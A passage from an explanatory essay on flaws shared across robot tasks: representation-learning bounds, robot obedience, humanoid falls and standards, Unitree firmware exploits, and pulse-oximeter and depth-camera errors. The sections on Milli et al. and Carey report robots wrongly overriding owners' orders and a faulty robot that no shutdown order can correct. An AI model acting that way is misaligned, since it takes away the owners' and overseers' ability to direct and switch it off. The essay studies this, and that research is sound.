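where $c$ depends on how complicated the final step is and $d$ is the error due to the representation. More data from the new task shrinks the second term and does nothing to the first. If $d$ is 0.05 and $c$ is 2, the bound falls from 0.25 with 100 examples to 0.07 with 10,000. With a million examples it is 0.052, and it never goes below 0.05.

Tripuraneni and colleagues define $d$ as the extra error that remains in the worst new task even with the best possible final step. So at least one task has an error floor of $d$, or some tasks have floors arbitrarily close to it, which an upper bound alone wouldn't prove. Other tasks may have no extra error.

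Suppose the household robot learned its representation from tasks in which an object's shape and weight mattered but its temperature never did. Nothing in those tasks trained the representation to include temperature. The robot later has to learn which cups of tea are too hot to hand to someone. Two cups that differ only in temperature produce the same numbers, so no final step can tell them apart, however many cups it learns from.

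The remedy is to have training tasks that differ in the right ways. Tripuraneni and colleagues measure this with a diversity parameter $\nu$. With $t$ training tasks and $n$ examples of each, their bound becomes, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C_H + tC_F}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_F}{m}}$$

where $C_H$ and $C_F$ measure how complicated the representation and the final step are. If the training tasks cover everything that new tasks will need, $\nu$ is well above zero and more training data makes the shared error as small as the designers like. If no training task depends on temperature, $\nu$ is zero for any set of new tasks that includes the tea, and the bound says nothing. Adding another 2,000 tasks about shape and weight wouldn't change that.

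Sharing a good representation greatly reduces the data a new task needs. In one example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the number of samples a new task needs depends on the length of the representation instead of the length of the raw input. If the representation has 100 numbers and the input has 10,000, the task needs roughly a hundredth of the data. Their theorem assumes that the learner can express the true representation and that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs. They leave relaxing these assumptions, and fine-tuning, to later work.

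### Wrong models of what people want

A robot can also have a prior about its owner's preferences. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a person who gives orders and a robot that decides whether to follow them. The robot assumes that the person's preferences are a weighted sum of certain features of each action, infers the weights from the orders, and does what seems best. If its model is right, the robot does at least as well as one that blindly obeys, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

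The robot can wrongly override an order when its model lacks a feature the owner cares about. Suppose the model covers speed and spills but not temperature, and assumes the owner wants more speed and fewer spills. The owner tells the robot to leave her tea on the counter for five minutes to cool. Under this model, waiting can never be the best action, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings her the tea.

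In simulations with 10 actions and 10 relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose preference model lacked some of those features disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features did no lasting harm, because the robot eventually learned to ignore them. Until then, it was more obedient. This suggests that a preference model meant for many tasks should include too many features rather than too few.

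Errors in other parts of the model can be less serious. If a robot acts on the preferences that best fit its owner's orders (the maximum-likelihood estimate), misjudging how often she makes mistakes only rescales all the weights and leaves its choices unchanged. The same error can change the choices of a fully Bayesian robot, even though that robot would do best if its model were correct.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether a robot that had seen only that order would have chosen the same action. If no features are missing, the actions should nearly always match, since some set of preferences will explain almost any sensible order. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and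 did not worsen long-run results when the set was complete.

Sharing the model should make this test more powerful. Suppose a robot with a complete model would agree with 98% of orders and one with a missing feature would agree with 90%. Over ten orders, the first would disagree 0.2 times on average and the second once, a difference that is hard to detect. If 20 such tasks pool their orders, the averages rise to 4 and 20.

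But orders can't always settle what a person wants, even if the model is complete. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is best under two different goals. Suppose a perfectly rational owner puts a cup on a high shelf. If the goal is to keep hot drinks away from a child, the shelf is the only good place. If the goal is just to clear the table, the sideboard would do equally well. A robot that starts with even odds on the two goals and sees the owner choose the shelf will raise its belief in the first goal to two thirds. If both places suited both goals equally well, its belief wouldn't change, however often it watched.

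Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines a more dangerous error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier argued that a robot unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because an order to shut down is evidence of their preferences. Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$.

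The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it believes about $\theta$, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. Each of these cases loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the average is negative whatever the human does. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond to it. The robot is uncertain about $\theta$ but not about the formula, so it never learns that the formula is wrong.

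If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot earns 1 point and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. Even hard-coded obedience fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works.

Carey also shows how a different error can make the test for missing features fail. Suppose the robot's model treats two actions as one, and the robot always performs the worse of the two. The human keeps choosing the better one, but the robot can't tell them apart, so it concludes that it predicted her perfectly. After the test period, it performs the worse action every time. Pooling 20 tasks would make this worse, because 200 correct predictions look like stronger evidence than ten.

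The test fails because it relies on the faulty model it is meant to check. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that still works if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong.

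## Two flawed robot bodies: a humanoid that falls when switched off and a shared firmware

Carey's shutdown module protects people only if a robot is safe once it is off. An industrial arm usually is, because electricity holds its joint brakes open against springs. When someone cuts the power, the springs close the brakes and the arm stops where it is. Engineers call this a safe state. A humanoid robot standing on two legs has no safe state, because it falls when its motors lose power and stop correcting its posture.

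### A fall of 620 joules

Take a robot with a mass of 70 kilograms and its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. Its potential energy is

$$E = mgh = 70 \times 9.81 \times 0.9 \approx 620 \text{ joules}$$

A fall releases slightly less, about 550 joules, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still about 10 centimetres up. If the robot topples like a stiff, uniform pole of length $\ell$, its top reaches the floor at a speed of $\sqrt{3g\ell}$. For a height of 1.8 metres, that is 7.3 metres per second, about five times the speed calculated earlier for an arm moving near an adult's hand. From a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.3 seconds. If the joints go limp, the robot crumples instead and probably lands more slowly, but it's harder to predict where.

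A force limit in the motors doesn't help, because gravity supplies the force. The robot weighs 687 newtons. If it came to rest with its whole weight on someone's hand, it would press with almost five times the 140-newton limit, even without moving.

A task reward can't remove the hazard either, because it only shapes the actions a controller chooses, and the controller can't move a robot that has no power. Training can make falls rarer, or teach the robot to keep its distance from people or fall gently while its motors still work. This lowers the chance that someone gets hurt, but the body will still fall when the power is off.

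In the earlier model's terms, $q$, the probability of a flaw, is 1 here because the designers know about the problem before they build anything. Only $s$, the chance that the flaw makes a given task fail, can change, and it varies a lot between tasks. A robot that folds laundry while seated has an $s$ near zero. One that helps a disabled owner out of bed has a higher $s$, because it leans over her and could fall on her if it were switched off.

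The hazard is also worst when people most need the off switch. If the robot is crushing someone's hand, a bystander has to choose between letting it continue and switching it off, which would drop a 70-kilogram machine on that person.

### Sitting down before switching off

IEC 60204-1, a safety standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. For a standing humanoid, a safe halt has to include getting down to the floor.

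Agility Robotics built something similar into Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the robot moves aside or stands still when it detects someone at a distance, and can fold its legs and sit if the person comes very close. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees as a person turns a corner. If sitting lowers the 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass to 0.4 metres, a fall releases 275 joules instead of 620. More importantly, a robot sitting in a stable position doesn't have to balance, so it is safe to switch off.

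The robot needs time to sit down, so it has to start while a person is still some distance away. Digit 5 is about 1.8 metres tall and can reach up to about 2.2 metres, so if it toppled stiffly with its arms raised, it could hit someone 2.2 metres away. Suppose sitting down takes two seconds (an invented figure) and a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. To be seated before the person comes within reach, the robot has to start when they are $2.2 + 2 \times 1.6 = 5.4$ metres away. This may be feasible in a warehouse aisle, but in a kitchen the person is often closer than that from the start, so the robot would have to do most of its work there sitting down.

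A humanoid carrying a load releases more energy when it falls. Digit 5 can repeatedly lift about 23 kilograms, and a box of that weight held at 1.5 metres adds about 340 joules.

A controlled sit-down also needs power and working motors. A small reserve battery could supply the power during a power cut. If sitting down takes two seconds at an average of 1 kilowatt, it uses only 2 kilojoules. But the battery wouldn't help if a knee motor failed or the balance software crashed.

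The robot also has to detect a person before it can sit down in response. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told reporters only that Digit 5 uses several types of vision-based sensor. If those sensors miss a child, the robot will stay standing beside her whatever task it is doing. Sitting down therefore removes part of the body's shared flaw but may introduce a flaw in the sensors that also affects every task.

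Adding brakes to the legs, as in an industrial arm, would stop the robot from crumpling but not from toppling. An object tips over once its centre of mass passes the edge of its base. If the edge of the foot is 12 centimetres from the point directly below the centre of mass, a robot with locked joints tips after leaning 7.6 degrees, and in mid-stride it may already be past that point. A wheeled base that extends 30 centimetres in each direction raises the tipping angle to 18 degrees. Such a robot is statically stable, meaning that it stays upright on level ground with its motors off, so wheels and braked arms restore the safe state. However, it can't climb stairs, which is one of the main reasons to build legs.

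### Standards for robots that balance

Standards bodies have recognised the problem but haven't yet settled the rules. The Humanoid Study Group of the IEEE, an international engineering association, devotes a long chapter to stability in *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025). The Robot Report says the group, which had over 60 members, aims for measurable definitions of stability, test methods, and standards for how robots respond when they fall. One proposed measure is to track the centre of mass in real time, according to Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*. A robot could use this to sit down before it loses its balance, but it wouldn't prevent a fall once the power had gone.

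The study is a roadmap rather than a standard. The group's leader, Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International, argues that existing standards overlook dynamic stability because they are meant for static, isolated machines (Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*).

The ISO 25785-1 project comes closest to filling the gap. BSI, Britain's national standards body, says in its notice of the proposal that a new standard is necessary because ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482 on personal care robots excludes industrial sites.

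The draft applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By definition, then, cutting the power does not reliably make them safe. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For household robots, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482, so the new standard would not cover the robot that shares a home with an infant, even if its maker sold the same body to factories.

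ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation in June 2026, and it was still under committee review in September. TecnoAndroid reports that 89 member countries must then vote on it. Novanta, a supplier with a seat in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), which would put publication around mid-2028. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, so customers may be using it for months before the standard is published.

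Other rules have moved faster but cover different matters. A new international standard for legged service robots tests how well they walk over stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to the Russian news report *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026). A robot could walk very well and still fall on someone when switched off. In China, where makers produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, the industry ministry has proposed a mandatory ethics standard. It mainly covers issues such as emotional dependence and privacy, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

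### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A humanoid can also injure people while it is switched on, and a lawsuit accuses one maker of playing down that danger. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post on the complaint, he alleges that the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force to do so during testing.

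Gruendel also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company "gutted" a safety plan after he presented it to prospective investors. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. When these reports appeared in November 2025, no court had tested either side's account.

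If the allegation about force is true, the robot has the same kind of unsafe affordance as the household gripper, but on a much larger scale. The company could lower the limits on speed and motor torque in software, which would help in normal use. But the refrigerator was allegedly damaged during a malfunction, when software limits may not hold. A weaker motor or a slipping clutch would still limit the force.

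### One codebase in four robots

Different robot bodies can also share a flaw. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoids G1 and H1. All of its models run firmware (the built-in software that operates the hardware) derived from one codebase, according to NVD (2025), the US government's vulnerability database. The code has two main branches, one for the G1 and one for the Go2.

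On 20 September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of any of the four models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knew. The researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, said a compromised robot could find and take over others nearby without human help. Their published demonstration only made a robot reboot, but even that could be dangerous. If the reboot interrupts a standing humanoid's balance control, the robot would fall as if someone had cut the power.

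*CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from the hacker group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), states that the flaw was present on every Go2, G1, H1 and B2 with current firmware. It lists tested versions only for the Go2 and G1. Those models represent the two main branches, so the claim about the H1 and B2 is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct.

In the $q$ and $s$ model, tasks fail independently once a flaw is present, but this doesn't hold if the flaw can pass from robot to robot. Suppose a warehouse has 40 robots, and an outsider has an independent 1% chance each year of taking over each one directly. If takeovers can't spread, the chance that all 40 are taken over in a year is $10^{-80}$. If a compromised robot always infects all the others, the chance is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or 33%. For real fleets, it would be somewhere between, since robots can be out of range or switched off.

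The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May 2025. AHA! records that in July the company said a fix might take years, and IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped replying that month. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, nearly five months after the first contact, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not address the flaw it had reported.

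### The updates and the 2026 disclosures

In February 2026, Makris and AHA! disclosed that Unitree's robots could not reliably distinguish a genuine firmware update from an altered one. According to NVD (2026), the problem appeared to affect all of Unitree's products at the time, but nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered update onto a robot without its owner's knowledge. An attacker would still need some other form of access.

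AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) suggests that Unitree digitally sign its updates so that a robot could check where they came from. The group didn't warn Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. That may be understandable after 2025, but it means we can't tell from the state of the flaw on the day of disclosure how quickly Unitree would have repaired it if warned.

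Some flaws seem to affect only part of the range. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), another record from the same month, lists certain firmware versions of the Go2 and Go2 EDU. The narrower list could mean that the other branch doesn't have the fault, or that nobody had looked for it there.

In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, the research version of the humanoid. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates both as high in severity and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected (*CVE-2026-76639*, 2026; *CVE-2026-76640*, 2026). One of the attacks could spread between robots. Laflamme tested this on two G1s in the same room, so, as Paganini points out in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), its reach in a large fleet is unknown. Unitree's other models share a codebase with the G1, which is a reason to check them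 but doesn't show that they have the same faults.

There was also no evidence that criminals were using the flaws. Despite its title, Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert* acknowledges this and attributes all the known attacks to security researchers.

Unitree responded better this time. Within about two months of Laflamme's report, it added a missing ownership check to its servers, which stopped strangers from using the Bluetooth attack on any G1 they chose, and it paid him $5,000. The faults in the robot's firmware were harder to repair. On 28 August, The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could not verify any firmware release that fixed them.

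### Are uniform systems easier to protect?

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, defended uniform systems in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They distinguished attacks that exploit a badly configured system from attacks that exploit software errors. An organisation with many different systems will probably configure some of them badly. If every computer is the same, a few experts can choose one good configuration and apply it, and any later repairs, everywhere. Uniformity is a weakness against attacks on software errors, so they recommended combining it with automated diversity, such as randomising how each computer arranges its memory. Administrators would still manage a single system.

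Unitree's server repair fits their argument well. The company changed one check in one place, which protected even G1 owners who had never heard of the flaw. If each robot or customer had used a separate service, Unitree would have had to repeat the change in every service and might have missed some.

The firmware record is less favourable. Sharing code makes a flaw easier to repair, but the maker still has to write and deliver the fix. In 2025, four Unitree models shared a flaw and waited a long time for its repair. This doesn't prove that diversity would have been better, because separate codebases would probably have contained more flaws in total, and Unitree might have repaired them even more slowly. But it does weaken any defence of uniformity that assumes prompt repair.

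Birman and Schneider's argument works when competent people choose the shared settings, but here the maker chose weak ones and owners had little power to change them. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to use isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn Bluetooth off, and added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Part of the 2025 flaw was a secret key built into the firmware. Giving each robot its own key would have been an easy way to add diversity without writing separate code for each model.

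The G1 did have some automated diversity, because its memory layout was random. Paganini describes this as an obstacle that Laflamme had to overcome. Laflamme succeeded, which suggests that randomisation made the attack harder without preventing it.

A shared flaw may be discovered sooner than a separate one, but this helps only if the maker acts on the reports. If a repair takes a year, the flaw can cause harm in every task during that year, and public disclosure may make attacks more likely in the meantime.

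### Update or new hardware

The body flaws and the firmware flaws differ most in what it takes to repair them.

| Flaw | What software can change | What needs different hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Falling without power | Distance from people, a controlled sit-down | A statically stable base, reserve power for sitting down |
| Excessive force, as alleged at Figure | Limits on speed and torque | A clutch or weaker motors, if the limit must survive a software fault |
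| Takeover of Unitree robots | The faulty firmware and server checks | Usually nothing |
| Unreliable checks on updates | Digital signatures | Possibly a protected chip, if the robot has nowhere safe to keep the check |

Software is much cheaper to change than hardware. In an invented example, a maker has sold 10,000 humanoids and a new base costs $2,000 to fit. Replacing every base would cost $20 million, whereas one software update can go to the whole fleet. An update can still come too late. Makris warned in 2025 that an attacker could disable a robot's ability to install new firmware without its owner noticing. A technician might then have to reinstall the software by hand, even though the robot's hardware was sound.

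A safety limit that exists only in software also depends on the security of that software. Laflamme notes that an attacker in control of a G1, which weighs about 90 pounds, could turn off its collision detection and other safety checks. The household robot's designers could choose between a slipping clutch and a cap on the motor current. If the firmware sets the cap, an attacker with the same control could raise it, but could not adjust a mechanical clutch remotely. Being mechanical also makes the clutch harder to correct if its limit is wrong for an infant.

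## Two flawed sensors: the pulse oximeter and the depth camera

Digit 5 can sit down for a person only if its sensors detect that person, and a sensor error can spoil every decision that uses the sensor. Biases and blind spots, the two kinds of sensor error defined earlier, each have a well-documented example. The pulse oximeter has a bias, and its readings influence many separate decisions about the same patient. The depth camera, which many robots use to measure distance, has a blind spot for glass.

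### How a pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a fingertip. It estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. Haemoglobin absorbs less red light and more infrared when it carries oxygen. Skin and bone absorb a steady amount of light, while arterial blood absorbs more with each heartbeat. The device therefore divides the pulsing part of each signal, $P$, by the steady part, $S$, and compares the two colours:

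$$R = \frac{P_{\text{red}}/S_{\text{red}}}{P_{\text{infrared}}/S_{\text{infrared}}}$$

Theory alone doesn't convert $R$ into an accurate saturation, so manufacturers calibrate the device on healthy volunteers. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers measure the true saturation in blood from an artery. A common textbook approximation to the resulting curve is

$$\text{saturation} = 110 - 25R$$

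An $R$ of 0.84 gives 89%, and an $R$ of 0.68 gives 93%. If something lowers the ratio by about a fifth, the oximeter will read 93% when the true value is 89%.

A pulse oximeter may read too high on dark skin because its red lamp emits a narrow range of wavelengths instead of a single one. With a single wavelength, melanin, the main skin pigment, would remove the same share of the pulsing light as of the steady light, so its effect would cancel out. But melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the range more strongly, so the light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer wavelength on average. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of that light, so $R$ falls and the reading rises. This is one proposed explanation, and there may be others. If most of the volunteers have light skin, the calibration won't correct the error.

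### Hidden low oxygen

According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin. They later found that the error was largest at saturations below 80%.

In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues looked for the same error in hospital records by comparing oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements taken within 10 minutes of them. One group had 1,333 White and 276 Black patients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital, with 10,789 pairs of measurements. The other had 7,342 White and 1,050 Black intensive care patients at 178 hospitals, with 37,308 pairs.

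The researchers selected oximeter readings between 92% and 96%, which look fairly safe, and checked how often the true saturation was below 88%. In Michigan, this happened in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients (88 of 749) and 3.6% of those from White patients (99 of 2,778). At the other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. In both datasets, the oximeter missed dangerously low saturation about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

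The study used recorded race instead of measured skin colour, and it could include only patients whose doctors had ordered arterial tests. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* also objects that the study pooled devices from several manufacturers, so it couldn't show whether every model has the problem.

A more recent British study measured skin tone with an instrument and tested five oximeter models that the National Health Service had supplied for home use. HealthDay's *Higher Peripheral Oxygen Saturation Measures Seen With Darker Skin Tone* (2026) reports that Martin and colleagues analysed 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 critically ill adults. All five models read an average of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for darker skin. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, between 1.2% and 26.9% of readings for lighter skin were above 94%, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% for darker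 skin.

An average shift of 1.5 points can have such a large effect because many readings lie close to a cut-off. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and the readings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. An upward bias of 1.5 points then raises the share of readings above 94% from 21% to 42%.

The result for all five models suggests that a second brand of oximeter is a poor check on the first. The second brand has a different manufacturer and software, but it probably errs in the same direction.

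### One reading in many decisions

In HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026), intensive care specialist Thomas Valley says a falsely normal reading can lead an ambulance crew to leave a patient at home, an emergency doctor not to admit her, or an intensive care doctor not to give her steroids for COVID-19.

Some of these decisions depend on each other. *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen to guide medical treatment* points out that guidelines recommended steroids for COVID-19 patients who were receiving oxygen. A high reading that delayed the oxygen could also delay the steroids, even if the doctor deciding on steroids never looked at the oximeter.

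A 2022 study by Fawzy and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements. According to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, this comparison included 1,216 patients, of whom 478 were Black, 460 White, 215 Hispanic and 63 Asian. Oximeters overestimated saturation in all three minority groups relative to White patients. *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*, a commentary, gives figures of 1.2% for Black and 1.1% for Hispanic patients. It describes these as shares of patients, but they appear to be average overestimates in percentage points. Fawzy's team then used a statistical model to estimate how much such errors delayed doctors in recognising that patients needed COVID-19 treatment.

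*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, a later study by the same group, examined actual delays and found that patients whose oximeters read too high received COVID-19 treatment later and were more likely to return to hospital. Once the researchers accounted for delays due to the oximeter, they found no significant racial or ethnic differences in either outcome. This is fairly good evidence that one sensor error led to both outcomes, although the analysis included only patients whose arterial tests had eventually revealed severe disease.

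The wider evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on bias. Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, found that patients with hidden low oxygen had organ failure scores similar to other patients' at first, but later had worse scores and were more likely to die in hospital. However, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about racial differences in the resulting harm, because the studies were few and used different methods.

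Severity scores can also pass the error on. Britain's National Early Warning Score, which hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, gives 3 points for a saturation of 91% or less and 2 points for 92% or 93%. A patient at 89% whose oximeter reads 93% scores 2 instead of 3, and so may miss the urgent review that a 3 on any one measure calls for.

Sleep clinics use oximeters to look for drops in saturation when a patient's breathing falters, so a constant error would cancel out. But the overestimate tends to grow as saturation falls, which makes drops look smaller. If saturation falls from 96% to 91% but the oximeter shows a fall from 96% to 93%, the apparent drop is 3 points, too small for a rule that requires 4. This may help explain why oxygen-based scoring picked up roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in White ones in a Mass General Brigham study, reported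 in Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). At that rate, a patient with 18 events an hour would appear to have about 14, which would change the usual classification from moderate to mild.

Models trained on hospital records can also learn the bias. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict whether a patient's saturation will fall below 90%, using oximeter readings as the correct answers. A patient at 89% whose oximeter reads 93% counts as healthy in both the training and test data, so the model will look accurate when it misses her. A model that predicts deaths would have more reliable answers to learn from, and it might learn to rely on other signs. Breathing rate contained some of the information the oximeter missed in *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer*, a study of 748 adults with COVID-19.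 When patients moved to intensive care, oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but Black or mixed-ethnicity patients had a lower median arterial saturation than White patients (93.0% versus 94.4%) and took more breaths a minute on average (31 versus 26).

### The same bias at three cut-offs

The same bias can cause an error in one use but not in another. Suppose again that a patient's true saturation is 89% and the oximeter reads 93%. A rule to act on readings of 90% or below would miss her, as would one with a cutoff of 92%, but a cutoff of 94% would still catch her.

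An error of this size is realistic. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* summarises a study of COVID-19 patients by Crooks and colleagues, in which oximeters overestimated true saturations of 85% to 89% by an average of 2.4 percentage points in White patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 5.8 in Asian patients. The table applies these averages to a true saturation of 89%.

| Patient group | Average reading | Act at 90% or below | Act at 92% or below | Act at 94% or below |
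|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.4% | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Black | 92.9% | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Asian | 94.8% | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Individual readings vary widely around these averages, so no rule would catch or miss a whole group. But the averages show how an audit could mislead. In this example, a hospital that checked its 90% rule for racial differences would find none, because the rule fails everyone. With a 92% rule and the same oximeter, it would find a difference between Black and White patients.

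In the model with $q$ and $s$, the sensor's bias is present in every use, but $s$, the chance that the bias makes a use fail, depends on the cut-off. A hospital could lower $s$ by raising a cut-off from 92% to 94%, but it would then send more healthy people for tests and would have to repeat the adjustment for every rule that uses the reading.

### Draft guidance and new sensors

The oximeter is a poor fit for the earlier arithmetic, which suggested that people would find a shared flaw sooner because more tasks could reveal it. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* says the first reports of problems in people with darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago. Hospitals have taken an enormous number of readings since then, but staff can't see the error in a reading without an arterial blood test taken at about the same time.

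In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Few seem to have documented doing so. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries for devices cleared since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour.

On 7 January 2025, the FDA proposed stricter recommendations in its draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. Manufacturers would test each device on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter in each skin colour group, according to KTVZ. Instructions would also warn users that skin colour may affect performance. The FDA expects some oximeters already on sale to meet the new criteria without major changes, and it intends to review their updated labels within 30 days.

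Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that commenters asked the FDA to follow an international standard then in development and to justify the larger sample. Van Alstin, in *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters*, expected a final version of the guidance in 2025. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page lists the draft but no final version. Even when final, the recommendations would not be legally binding.

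Manufacturers have also developed fixes. Philips (2026) announced in July that the FDA had cleared a finger clip with improved optics. The company says that accuracy differed by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin groups at true saturations of 85% to 100%. Medtronic has clearance for a new processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Both are manufacturers' claims, and neither is evidence that fewer patients miss treatment. But if the claims hold up in hospitals, a single new component would improve the oxygen decision, the admission decision and the severity score together.

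### Why depth cameras lose glass

A depth camera produces an image in which each pixel holds a distance. A structured-light camera projects a known infrared pattern and calculates distance from how the pattern shifts. A time-of-flight camera times how long infrared light takes to return. A stereo camera finds the same point in two views and uses the formula

$$z = \frac{fb}{d}$$

where $z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $b$ the gap between the two lenses and $d$ the shift of the point between the views.

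All three methods depend on light coming back from the surface in front of the camera. Glass lets much of it through, and polished metal reflects it in one direction, often away from the lens. *ClearGrasp* (Sajjan, Moore and colleagues, 2019) describes two resulting errors. A bright reflection can leave a hole in the depth image, where the camera reports no distance. Light can also pass through the object and reflect off whatever is behind it, so the camera reports the distance to the background.

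For example, a stereo camera might be mounted 60 centimetres above a table, with a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 5 centimetres apart. The top of a glass 12 centimetres tall should shift by 62.5 pixels between the two images. If the camera matches the wood grain visible through the glass instead, it measures a shift of about 50 pixels and records the table's depth. This is worse than a hole in the depth map, because later software has no sign that anything is missing.

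The household robot could then fail at several tasks because of the same glass. It can't load the glass into the dishwasher, because it finds nothing to grip. It may put a plate on top of the glass, because that part of the table looks free, or knock the glass over while reaching for something else. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn in *UA-Depth* that local depth errors can cause failures in grasping, path planning and collision checks when the software treats every pixel as equally reliable.

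### Grasping before and after repair

*ClearGrasp* was an early attempt to repair the depth image with software. Three neural networks use the colour image to estimate which pixels belong to transparent objects, which way each surface faces, and where objects begin and end. The system deletes the camera's distances for the transparent pixels and fills them in again from the estimated shapes. Without the deletion, the typical depth error rose from 3.8 to 5.4 centimetres.

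Sajjan and colleagues trained a picking robot on 500 attempts with each kind of depth image, raw and repaired, and tested it on another 50. Repairing the images raised the success rate from 64% to 86% with a suction cup and from 12% to 72% with a two-finger gripper. The same blind spot was much more harmful with the gripper, perhaps because fingers have to reach down both sides of an object. The robot had not learned to compensate for it in 500 practice attempts with the raw images.

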